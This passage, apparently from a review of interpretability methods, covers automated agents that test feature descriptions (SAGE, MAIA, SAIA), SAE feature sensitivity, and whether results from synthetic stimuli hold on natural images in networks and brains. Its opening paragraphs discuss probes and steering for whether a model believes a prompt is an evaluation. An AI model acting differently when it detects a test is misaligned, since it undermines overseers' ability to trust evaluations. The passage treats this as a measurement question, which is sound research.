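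Steering with the same probe worked much better than reading it. On WildChat, steering raised the share of marked answers from 14.8 per cent to 37.5 per cent or lowered it to 0.9 per cent. This may be because the probe's direction combines a real signal about evaluation with signals about topic and format, which vary so much between natural prompts that they hide it. A large push along the direction would still change whether the model treats a prompt as a test. The retraining may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would make the probes less accurate because Donnelly and colleagues had built them on the original model.

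The system prompts in this experiment could be adapted into a better test of the probes. Researchers could give the model one set of multiple-choice questions and tell it, in many different wordings, either that the questions are an evaluation or that they are not. A probe that detects format would give the same value in both conditions, and so would one that responds to the word "evaluation", provided that both statements contain it. A probe that detects the model's belief should give different values in the two conditions.

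## Can AI systems design the test stimuli?

The OpenAI team spent months on ten curve detectors, while a single SAE can have a million features. Researchers have therefore started giving the whole process to AI systems called automated interpretability agents. In these systems, a language model looks at the inputs that most activate a feature, proposes a description, writes or draws new inputs to test it, and revises the description if the activations don't fit. The counterexample search by Ma and colleagues automated only part of this process, because people had already chosen to test the claim that the features detect reasoning.

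### One feature, step by step

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features in language models, describes one feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, put this feature through the following loop, using GPT-5 as the language model:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that most activate the feature and proposes four descriptions.
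2. For each description, it writes a short text that should activate the feature.
3. The program runs the text through Qwen3-4B and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the description, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
5. The loop repeats until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every description, or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. GPT-5 then combines the accepted ones.

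"Won't" and "don't" both gave an activation of zero, so the Neuronpedia description was wrong. The feature responds to the end of "can't".

Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, fires on code that uses locks to stop two processes from changing the same data at once. To check whether it was detecting the word "lock", the agent tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature's activation stayed at its baseline.

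Descriptions that nobody has tested this way are often too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Text written from that description didn't activate the feature, but text about the programming language Dart did. A second feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

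### Sufficient and specific descriptions

A description is sufficient if inputs that fit it activate the feature, and specific if inputs that don't fit it leave the feature inactive. Suppose a feature fires at "can't" and nothing else:

| Description | Texts that fit | Texts that don't fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions with "n't" | "Won't" fails to activate it | None activates it | Too broad, so not sufficient |
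| "Can't" in a question | All activate it | "I can't swim" activates it | Too narrow, so not specific |
| "Can't" | All activate it | None activates it | Correct |

Tests of sufficiency and specificity can catch descriptions that are too broad and too narrow, respectively, but both tests depend on the choice of inputs. For example, if a feature responds only to "can't", the overly broad description "contractions with 'n't'" would still pass a sufficiency test if every test sentence contained "can't".

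Han and colleagues measured sufficiency by having a language model write new sentences from each description, then calculating the share that activated the feature above half of its highest activation on the original ten texts. They also had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activations on existing texts, some of which activated it strongly and others weakly. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations depends on both sufficiency and specificity.

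| Layer 23 of | Description | New sentences that worked | Correlation on existing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Neuronpedia | 12% | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | After the loop | 67% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | Neuronpedia | 9% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | After the loop | 28% | 0.67 |

In Qwen3-4B, the loop tripled the share of sentences that worked but barely changed the correlation. Predicting activations on existing text can therefore miss much of what is wrong with a description. Most of the new sentences still failed after the loop. These figures are rough because they average only ten features per layer.

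Existing text may be too easy a test because few of the inactive examples are near misses. If a feature doesn't activate on a recipe, it could still detect either "can't" or all "contractions with 'n't'", but if it doesn't activate on "won't", the broader description is wrong. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore select negative sentences that resemble the positive ones. They report that these close negatives are better at refuting descriptions and expose biases in existing methods.

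### MAIA and edited photographs

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the system that made the loop widely known. In MAIA, GPT-4V, which could read text and images, wrote short Python programs that called other tools. One tool fetched the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activated a unit, another generated images from a written prompt, and a third edited an existing image.

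MAIA could generate images to test the same object in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child. It could also edit part of a photograph, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse, a combination that ImageNet is unlikely to contain. To limit confirmation bias, it could ask a new instance of GPT-4V, with no access to the earlier experiments, to describe the results.

MIT CSAIL's project page, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes a practical use of the agent, MAIA. The researchers took a classifier trained on four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. MAIA picked out units that responded to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only these units was much more accurate when the breeds appeared against other backgrounds.

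Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions on 100 units from each of three vision networks. GPT-4 turned each description into seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions from MILAN, an earlier system that used only the photographs that activated each unit most. They often predicted activations as well as descriptions written by human experts using the same tools.

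This is a reasonable test of sufficiency but a weak test of specificity. For a unit described as detecting "intricate masks", the neutral prompts included a red bus and a field of flowers, so a unit that responded to any face would pass. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. MAIA used GPT-4V, which is far behind the best models of 2026, so an agent built on a newer model might need less guidance.

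### SAIA and self-reflection

MAIA stops when it reaches a conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that tests its conclusion on new images and resumes the search if the test fails. SAIA looks for attributes that raise a classifier's score for an object, rather than for what a hidden unit detects.

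In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote ten image prompts for teddy bears in those settings and ten for teddy bears elsewhere. The highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Because all 20 prompts specified a teddy bear, this comparison is a better test of specificity than comparing masks with buses.

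Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers that each relied on an attribute known in advance, drawn from 18 types. One classifier gave its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird anywhere else. SAIA's descriptions got better over successive rounds at predicting which of 20 new images would score high, and they predicted this better than MAIA's did. But SAIA uses almost the same test to decide whether to keep a description, so some of the improvement over rounds comes from that selection.

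Comparing the descriptions with the known answers is a more independent test. GPT-4 was given the true attribute and two descriptions, and chose the closer one. When the tested model relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of three rival methods 59 to 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Self-reflection therefore seems to help only modestly.

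SAIA had more trouble with combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers that each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required both to be present, but in only one of the five that required just one of the two. MAIA did not find both attributes in any of the ten.

A bench detector might respond to wooden benches and to any bench on a beach. If the agent describes it as detecting "wooden benches" and its negative images all show metal benches in parks, every image will score as predicted. The description is sufficient but not specific, and only a metal bench on a beach would reveal the problem. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. A factorial design would test that combination only if the agent had already included beaches as a factor.

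### Activation rates

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a description of a unit by measuring its activation rate. An image generator makes a set of images from the description, and the activation rate is the share of them that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. For unit 162 in a ResNet-18, the top photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so "curly dense coat" is the better description. Even 0.26 is well above the 0.01 expected from random photographs, perhaps because some of the generated images of beards also contained curly hair.

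On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best earlier method. However, they discard every description that scores below the average and then recompute the average. For example, if four descriptions have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and dropping the last two raises it to 0.85 without improving any description. Without this verification step, the method scored 72.9 per cent, which is still clearly ahead. Some of that lead may come from another filter, which skips units whose strongest activations are not far above their typical ones.

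The activation rate measures only whether the described feature is sufficient to activate the unit. A unit that fires for any kind of fur would also score highly for "curly dense coat", and no image in the test could show that the description was too narrow.

### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues took the method back to neuroscience in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026). They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They tested the new images on "digital twins" of these neurons rather than on monkeys. The twins are networks that predict each neuron's response, trained on recordings made while monkeys looked at photographs.

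For each neuron, Lad and colleagues used the twin to pick the 15 ImageNet images with the highest predicted responses. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these images and summarised the captions in a description, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 produced new images from that description. The description for one V4 neuron was of a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature, and the new images showed round, glossy shapes with bright highlights. For neurons with enough baseline activity, Lad and colleagues also described the images that suppressed the response. They didn't revise any description after testing it.

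A description rarely specifies a feature's exact position, size or angle in the image, so Lad and colleagues shifted, resized and rotated each new image to find the version with the strongest predicted response. This search could make any image look effective, so they also ran it on random images. The table shows the share of neurons that passed each threshold, measured against their responses to photographs.

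| Area | Threshold | Images from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below 5th percentile (suppression) | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Below 5th percentile (suppression) | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control shows that the search alone doesn't explain the result, but the comparison may not be quite fair. The figures for descriptions count each neuron's best image. One random photograph has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, and the best of ten would do so about 40 per cent of the time even without a search. The 8.8 per cent therefore looks like the result for a typical random image rather than the best of several. At the 99th percentile, the best of ten unsearched photographs would pass only about 10 per cent of the time. Choosing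 the best of ten can't easily explain the larger gap there, so the descriptions must capture a good deal of what excites V4 neurons.

The descriptions capture what activates a neuron, at least in the twin. The same twin chose the original photographs and judged the new images, so a mistake in its model of a neuron could go undetected at both stages. The test also covers only sufficiency, because Lad and colleagues didn't check whether images that didn't fit the description failed to activate the neuron.

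### Feature sensitivity in text

When text written from a description fails to activate an SAE feature, either the description is wrong or the feature misses some of what it should detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this ambiguity by generating text from examples instead of a description. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

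Most features had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

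The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the original excerpts without knowing which had activated the feature. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that did not activate it as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 per cent for texts that did. Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. But a rater who hadn't noticed what the excerpts had in common would also call a failed text indistinguishable, so some of these features may detect something narrower than people saw.

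The averages also exclude rare features and those that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the excerpts. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features sampled from the largest SAEs. The remaining features are probably simpler than average, and the excluded ones could have quite different sensitivity.

Sensitivity counts any activation above zero, so it can't test a claim about how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired each of 80 artificial features with a correct description and a false one that swapped the inputs causing strong and moderate activation. Scoring methods based on whether the feature fired scored the correct description higher for at most 22 features. A method that used the size of the activation did so for all 80.

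### What an image generator can't control

Unlike a renderer, an image generator can't reliably change only one property of a scene. Two prompts that differ by one word may produce different lighting, poses and backgrounds, and an editing model may change more than instructed. Some of SAIA's images of teddy bears in educational settings included a child and others didn't, which helped SAIA correct its hypothesis. If they had all included a child, SAIA couldn't have used them to tell whether the setting or the child explained the response.

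The generator may also produce images that don't match the agent's prompt. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of these trials and changed its approach or ignored the images. Unrelated images are easier to detect than subtle errors, such as a bench that should be metal but looks slightly wooden, so agents need manipulation checks as much as human experimenters do.

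Image generators draw some subjects poorly. When Ji and colleagues studied a network trained on satellite photographs, the generated images looked very different from real aerial views. The activation rate averaged 75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes. A low rate can therefore mean that the image is wrong rather than the description.

Biases are harder to detect when the generator and the language model share them. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always produced a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, such images will all score highly without revealing why. The agent could include a woman in the prompt, but a language model that also associates ties with men may not generate that test. When the researchers forced the generator to favour men, SAIA still identified the reliance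 but needed more rounds. Its descriptions were also less accurate for classifiers with unusual biases, such as a tie detector biased towards women.

Cost limits how many features an agent can examine. SAIA's full ten rounds cost about $3 per classifier in 2025, and at that rate a million features would cost about $3 million. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by first selecting the few dozen features a task needs and having an agent name only those. It still recommends that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

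An agent doesn't need an image generator for properties that a program can draw. MAIA already wrote Python, and an agent could similarly write a renderer, then vary an arc's radius and orientation by exact amounts.

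## Do results from synthetic stimuli hold on natural data?

A renderer can vary an arc precisely, but a network that classifies photographs doesn't normally receive isolated arcs as input. A unit's responses to drawings could therefore be perfectly regular and still be misleading about how it responds to photographs. To test this, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes that physiologists had used in monkey experiments, described each unit by its responses, and then looked at the photographs that activated the same units.

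The shapes came from studies of V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. Many V4 neurons seem to respond to how an object's outline curves at a particular place, such as a sharp point on its left side. The set has 51 closed shapes, each at up to eight rotations. Pospisil and colleagues drew them in white on black, small enough to fit inside the image patch that a unit in AlexNet's second layer covers.

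### A model of curvature and position

To summarise a unit's responses, Pospisil and colleagues used a model that physiologists had developed for V4. It describes each point on a shape's outline by two numbers: the curvature *c*, which is negative for a dent and close to 1 for a sharp point, and the direction *a* of that point from the shape's centre. The predicted activation is

*k* × max [ exp(−(*c* − *c*₀)² / 2*s*²) × exp(−(*a* − *a*₀)² / 2*w*²) ]

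*c*₀ and *a*₀ are the unit's preferred curvature and direction, *s* and *w* set how quickly the response drops with distance from those values, and *k* sets the overall scale. Each exponential is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the match gets worse. The model uses the best-matching point on the outline, so one sharp point in the right place is enough for it to predict a strong response.

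Conv2-113, unit 113 in the second layer, fitted this model well. It preferred a curvature of 1.0 and a direction of 135°, or upper left, with a *w* of 23°. Rotating a shape with a single sharp point 45° away from that direction would therefore cut the predicted activation to about 15 per cent of its maximum. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.78, so the model accounted for about 61 per cent of the variance. The eight shapes that activated the unit most all had a sharp point at the upper left, unlike the eight that activated it least.

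The model does not fit arbitrary responses well. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's activations among the shapes, the correlation fell below 0.07 for 99 per cent of units.

### What the photographs showed

Pospisil and colleagues then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network. For each unit, they found the patches that activated it most and traced the activation back through the strongest connections to see which parts of each patch had caused it. Conv2-113 responded most to lines at one orientation, and texture roughly perpendicular to those lines suppressed it most. The synthetic shapes with a sharp point at the upper left also had long edges leading to that point, so either a line detector or a detector of sharp points would have responded most to them.

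Moving the drawings had already cast doubt on whether the unit detects points on an object's outline. With the shapes 13 pixels left of centre, the unit's overall response was still 87 per cent of its maximum, but its activations for the individual shapes were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre. A unit that detects outline points should prefer the same shapes in both places.

The results for later layers were more encouraging. The table compares five units from AlexNet's second, third and fifth convolutional layers. The digit after "Conv" gives the layer.

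| Unit | What the shapes suggested | What activated it in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | A sharp point at the upper left | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-020 | A moderate bulge in almost any direction | Upper borders of bright forms, such as flames |
| Conv3-156 | A moderate bulge in almost any direction | Lower borders of light objects, such as dog paws |
| Conv5-144 | A sharp point at the top | Wolf ears and steeples |
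| Conv5-161 | A gentle bulge near the top | Rounded tops of white dogs' heads |

The two Conv5 units match their photographs in both curvature and direction. The Conv3 units match less closely. Their fitted tuning for direction is so broad (*w* = 171°) that a bulge on the opposite side of the shape would still give 57 per cent of the maximum response, whereas the photographs share a clear direction. Pospisil and colleagues judged the matches by eye, using the ten best-fitting units in each layer, so there is no score for how much better the middle layers matched.

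They also compared the best photograph with the best shape for each of these units. The photograph produced about twice the activation in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the last layer. Some of this gap comes from comparing 50,000 photographs with 362 shapes. If a unit's activations followed the same exponential distribution for both, the largest of 50,000 would still average about 1.8 times the largest of 362. The number of images may therefore explain most of the twofold gap in the early layers, but the eightfold gap in the last layer is too large to explain this way.

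Even in the last layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category, the shapes that units preferred made sense for their categories. Of the ten best-fitting units, five stood for animals such as the red wolf and the kit fox, and preferred shapes with a dent between two upward points, like a pair of ears. The other five stood for things like golf balls and bathing caps, and preferred rounded tops. In their published reply to reviewers, Pospisil and colleagues argue that artificial stimuli can be "quite diagnostic" even when they drive a unit over only a small part of its range. They also accept that only a minority of units match the model once the photographs and the range of activation are taken into account. Both points seem right. Shape is part of what these last-layer units respond to, but the drawings alone don't show how small a part it is.

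### Why a result might not carry over

AlexNet's training photographs contain few, if any, isolated white shapes on black, and such unfamiliar inputs can push a unit's activation too high or too low. In the first layer, the shapes produced a wider range of activations than photographs did, because their hard, bright edges lined up with the filters. From the first fully connected layer onwards, the shapes covered only a third to a half of the range covered by an equal number of photographs. Across the network, 13 per cent of units gave zero for every shape. These units may still be sensitive to curvature, but only when the image also contains something else, such as fur or colour.

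Context can also change the response to a shape. Conv3-334 fires at circles near the centre of its patch, but circular edges entering from the side suppress it. One circle on a blank background would never reveal this, though a photograph of a crowded shelf of plates might. AlexNet's early layers also divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighbouring channels at the same position, so a textured background could weaken the response to an unchanged outline.

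This effect is stronger in brains. Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, presented mice with moving textures whose edges covered a range of 5°, 25° or 45° of orientation. Widening the range from 5° to 45°, the width typical of natural images, multiplied the number of responding neurons in the primary visual cortex by 2.2 and roughly doubled the average response. The neurons' orientation tuning did not explain the increase. Patterns around the small region that a neuron responds to usually suppress its response, and a mixture of orientations suppressed it less. A tuning curve measured with stripes at one orientation at a time would therefore underestimate the response to a natural scene.

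A convolutional unit's activation depends only on its patch of the input, unless the network has a step that combines distant positions. Missing context is a much bigger problem for features in language models, because a template sentence tested on its own leaves out all the earlier text that could change their activation.

A third risk is a property that nobody thought to vary. Conv4-203 looks like a circle detector on plain shapes, but among photographs it favours vehicle wheels. Pospisil and colleagues used white shapes on black, and noticed that many of the units they picked out preferred bright regions. They assume that black shapes on white would have turned up more units that prefer dark regions. The choice of colours affected which units looked well tuned, although it was not part of the hypothesis.

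### Neurons with two preferences

The stimulus set may also miss a unit's second preference. For example, cats and cars both raise the activation of unit 4e:55. Two recent studies describe a less obvious case, in which one feature excites a neuron and a different one suppresses it.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, recorded from neurons in monkey V4 and trained a network to predict each neuron's response to natural images. They then searched 500,000 photographs for the ten that the network predicted would excite each neuron most ("preferred") and the ten it predicted would excite the neuron least ("anti-preferred"), and showed these to the monkeys. The typical preferred photograph produced a stronger response than 98.5 per cent of randomly chosen ones. The typical anti-preferred photograph produced a weaker response than about 94 per cent of them, and reduced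 neurons' activity below its level for a blank grey screen. The anti-preferred photographs contained features as vivid as those in the preferred ones.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found the same pattern in V4 and in V1, the first visual area, for many neurons that stay fairly active at rest. The neurons' responses rose roughly linearly as images became less like the suppressing feature and more like the exciting one. Much of this analysis relies on digital twins' predictions for 1.2 million images, so the recordings by Gondur and colleagues are firmer evidence that the suppression is real.

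Gondur and colleagues measured the skewness of each neuron's or unit's response distribution, which is near 0 when there is a tail at both ends and around 2 when there is one long tail of strong responses. The median was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 for units in a late layer. The network units look more one-sided, but their activations were taken after a step that sets every negative value to zero, which hides any suppression. The OpenAI team found that, before this step, the most negative values of unit 3b:379 came from curves more than 45° away from its preferred orientation.

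If an experimenter draws shapes on a blank background and records only the final activation, a shape that the unit ignores and a shape that suppresses it both give zero. In a photograph that also contains the unit's preferred curve, the first shape would change nothing, but the second could switch the unit off. The experimenter could tell the two apart by recording the value before the activation function sets negative numbers to zero, or by drawing each shape beside a curve that already activates the unit.

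### The dispute over natural and artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists were debating this question long before anyone tested InceptionV1 with synthetic curves. In 2005, Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon argued for artificial stimuli, while Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued for natural ones. Each side can point to real failures of the other's method.

Natural images are hard to learn from because many of their properties vary together. A common way to estimate a neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light that it responds to, is to average the images that came just before it fired. Suppose a cell responds to a single pixel, and in photographs the pixel beside it is nearly always about as bright. The average will then show two bright pixels, although the second has no effect on the cell. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with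 Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, point out that the estimate is also biased because brightness in natural scenes is not spread evenly around its average. Researchers already had corrections for the correlations between pixels, and the paper develops one for the uneven spread.

Artificial stimuli avoid these biases, but results from them may not hold for natural stimuli. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) recorded 172 marmoset retinal cells, first with random flickering squares and then with natural movies. These cells have a centre, where the right kind of light excites them, and a surround, where the same light has the opposite effect. The estimated surround was stronger with movies in all four groups of cells, while the centre grew significantly only in the OFF midget cells.

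Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to what they are seeing. The movies might instead have constrained the receptive field estimates less than the noise did. They think this can't fully explain the difference, because retinal cells are known to have surrounds and the estimates from noise mostly lacked them. Testing both sets of estimates on a third stimulus would have helped decide between the two explanations, but the recordings didn't include one.

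A trained network's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so its units can't adapt like this, but their estimated tuning can still depend on the stimuli. Suppose a unit's activation is *c* + *ct*, where *c* is the strength of a curve and *t* is the amount of texture around it. On a blank background *t* is 0, so each increase of 1 in *c* raises the activation by 1. In photographs where *t* averages 1, the same increase raises it by 2 on average. Two researchers using these different stimuli could both correctly report sensitivities that differ by a factor of two.

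### Evidence that results do transfer

*Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* reports a success for artificial stimuli.

That study used random flickering bars to work out how some neurons come to prefer one direction of movement. The resulting description might have been a product of the bars, so the study repeated the analysis on other researchers' recordings of cat V1 neurons responding to noise and short natural movies. The description still held after a correction for the correlations in the movies.

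*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a test in the opposite direction, from natural to synthetic stimuli. The researchers trained a network to predict the signals that the retina sends to a region of the mouse midbrain, using only responses to natural movies. They then tested it on two standard laboratory stimuli that were not used in training: a screen that flickers at changing speeds and contrasts, and a bright bar moving in eight directions. The network accurately predicted the recorded responses to both in all three mice. Its predictions of each nerve ending's preferred direction and orientation also closely matched the measured ones.

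A network trained only on movies reproduced the tuning to bars, so the tuning must follow from something the retina also does with natural scenes rather than from a quirk of the laboratory. This doesn't show that an experimenter could predict responses to movies from responses to bars, which a claim based on drawings requires, because many different rules could produce the same responses to eight moving bars but different responses to a forest.

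A model's outputs can also match biology even when its intermediate steps don't. Bertram and colleagues examined a model of mouse vision whose outputs had realistic selectivity for orientation and direction. But its early layers contained groups of units that stayed strongly active for every moving pattern in every direction, and the mouse retina has nothing like them.

Victor thinks both sides of the dispute want to describe a system over a wide range of inputs while driving it in the normal way. He thinks the gap looks wide mainly because the mathematics of natural images is incomplete. One well-understood part is the power spectrum, which falls as 1/*f*², where *f* is spatial frequency, so coarse patterns contribute much more to the contrast of a natural scene than fine ones do. Victor explains that if you step forward into a scene, distant objects look larger and some near ones pass behind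 you, but what you see is still a natural scene. The statistics therefore have to stay the same when the scale changes, and 1/*f*² is the only spectrum for which they do.

If more properties of natural images had explanations like this, experimenters could vary them as deliberately as they now vary the radius of an arc, but for now that is mostly a hope. Victor points out that images with a 1/*f*² spectrum and no other constraint don't look natural at all. The argument is more convincing for textures, where researchers can already build images from known rules.

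### Checking a curve detector on photographs

The OpenAI team's work on unit 3b:379 shows how to check a result from drawings against natural data. The team couldn't rely on the top photographs, which show only the extreme, or on a random sample, since the unit is inactive on 89 per cent of image patches. It therefore divided the unit's range into bands 100 wide and took the same number of images from each band. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 of them without seeing their activations, using four categories:

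- **Curve:** an arc near the preferred orientation, across most of the image
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar arc with a clear defect, such as being too flat
- **Opposing curve:** an arc more than 45° from the preferred orientation
- **Unrelated:** no curve

The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images labeled as curves had the highest activations. At lower activations, many images that activated the unit were labeled neither curve nor imperfect curve. The team used attribution to look for what had activated the unit in these images and found subtle curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of arcs produced afterimages. The labels probably contain errors, but using attribution to correct them biases the results a little toward the hypothesis that the unit detects curves. Attribution here shows the image in terms of the previous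 layer's units, many of which detect lines and small curves, so almost any patch might look somewhat curved.

To decide how much the weak activations matter, the team weighted each level of activation by how much it contributes to the unit's average output. A simplified example shows the difference this makes:

| Activation | Share of all patches | Share of these with a curve | Contribution to average activation |
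|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | — | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 40% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 10 |

Only about 45 per cent of the patches that activate this imaginary unit contain a curve, but curves supply 65 per cent of the total points: 4 of the 10 from weak activations and 9 of the 10 from strong ones. For the real unit, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake.

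Fifty-five per cent is lower than the results on drawings would suggest. It is still good evidence that curves are the main thing the unit passes on to later layers, especially as almost all of its strongest activations were responses to curves. However, the figure comes from one unit and one labeller, who had helped form the hypothesis.

It also does not measure how many curves the unit misses. In the team's data, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the unit was weakly active or silent. This may be because strong activations are rare. If a labeller wrongly saw a curve in 2 per cent of the silent patches, those mistakes would be 1.8 per cent of all patches, which could easily outnumber the patches with a clear curve. The team left out a measure of missed curves for this reason. It is therefore much less certain that 3b:379 fires *whenever* a suitable curve is present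 than that a curve is present when it fires strongly.

The team also rotated natural images and recorded how each curve detector in the layer responded. Every unit's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation fell, another's rose. Rotating a photograph changes one property by a known amount while keeping the textures, shadows and clutter that a drawing leaves out. But this approach works only for properties that an experimenter can change in an existing photograph, which excludes the curvature of a cup's rim, since flattening the rim would mean redrawing the cup.

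### The unit that detected cups

In the next layer, drawings had made unit 4a:406 look like an upward curve detector with extra responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. The team decided it was better to think of the unit as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

This explains why the drawings were confusing. A round rim seen at an angle is an ellipse, with a gentle arc at the top and bottom and a tight bend at each end. A single drawn arc matches only one of these curves, and the responses to arcs at other angles may come from the others. However finely the renderer varied orientation and curvature, it would never draw a whole rim.

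The photographs don't settle what the unit detects either, because cups and pans have handles, dark insides and shiny edges, and the unit might be responding to any of these. The natural next step is to go back to drawings and test complete ellipses at different tilts, with and without the side of a cup below them. A unit that detects tilted circles should respond to the ellipse alone, while one that detects cups should also need the side. The team calls the choice between the two descriptions a judgement call, since layer 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects, but this test could replace some of that judgement with measurement.

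### Stimuli between drawings and photographs

Researchers can also build images that share chosen statistics with photographs. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, made textures this way from 32 photographs. They measured how strongly a bank of filters responded to each photograph at different orientations and scales, and how those responses were correlated. They then adjusted random noise until its measurements matched the photograph's. The result resembles the material in the photograph, such as bark or gravel, without copying any particular piece of it.

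For each texture they also made a control with the same amount of contrast at every orientation and scale, but without the relationships between the filters' responses, so comparing the two tests for those relationships alone, as a minimal pair would. Neurons in V1 respond equally to both on average, whereas neurons in V2, the next area, respond more to the naturalistic texture. Stripes and bars had revealed little difference in selectivity between the two areas.

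Ziemba and colleagues measured the preference with an index, the difference between the two responses divided by their sum. When the image just filled the region that a V2 neuron responds to directly, the index averaged 0.08, meaning the response to the naturalistic texture was about 17 per cent stronger. With the largest images it averaged 0.18, or about 44 per cent stronger. They changed only how much of the texture was visible, so the middle of the image was identical in both cases. An experiment that used only small patches would have detected the preference but badly underestimated its size.

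To test a network unit, an experimenter could paste the same drawn arc onto hundreds of photographic backgrounds and measure the unit's orientation tuning curve on each. If the curves all peak at the same orientation, the tuning holds in clutter, but if the peaks scatter, the result from the blank background was a special case. The test is still artificial because a pasted arc has edges that no camera would record, and tests that use photographs edited by an image generator are artificial too. But when a result holds on blank backgrounds and fails on photographic ones, the experimenter knows that the background caused the failure, which comparing drawings with whole photographs could not show.

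### Predicting activations on unseen photographs

The most demanding check is to use the tuning measured on drawings to predict a unit's activations on natural images not used in the experiment. For a curve detector, the experimenter would fix the heat map of orientation and curvature, measure the curves in new photographs, look up the predicted activations and compare them with the real ones. A failed prediction would reveal any of the problems above, even one the experimenter had not considered.

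Vystrčilová and colleagues did something similar with the retina. They took the spatial part of each cell's receptive field from one kind of stimulus and used it to predict responses to the other. The table gives the approximate average correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

| Cells | Movies, using movies | Movies, using noise | Noise, using noise | Noise, using movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
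| OFF midget | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| OFF parasol | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| ON parasol | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
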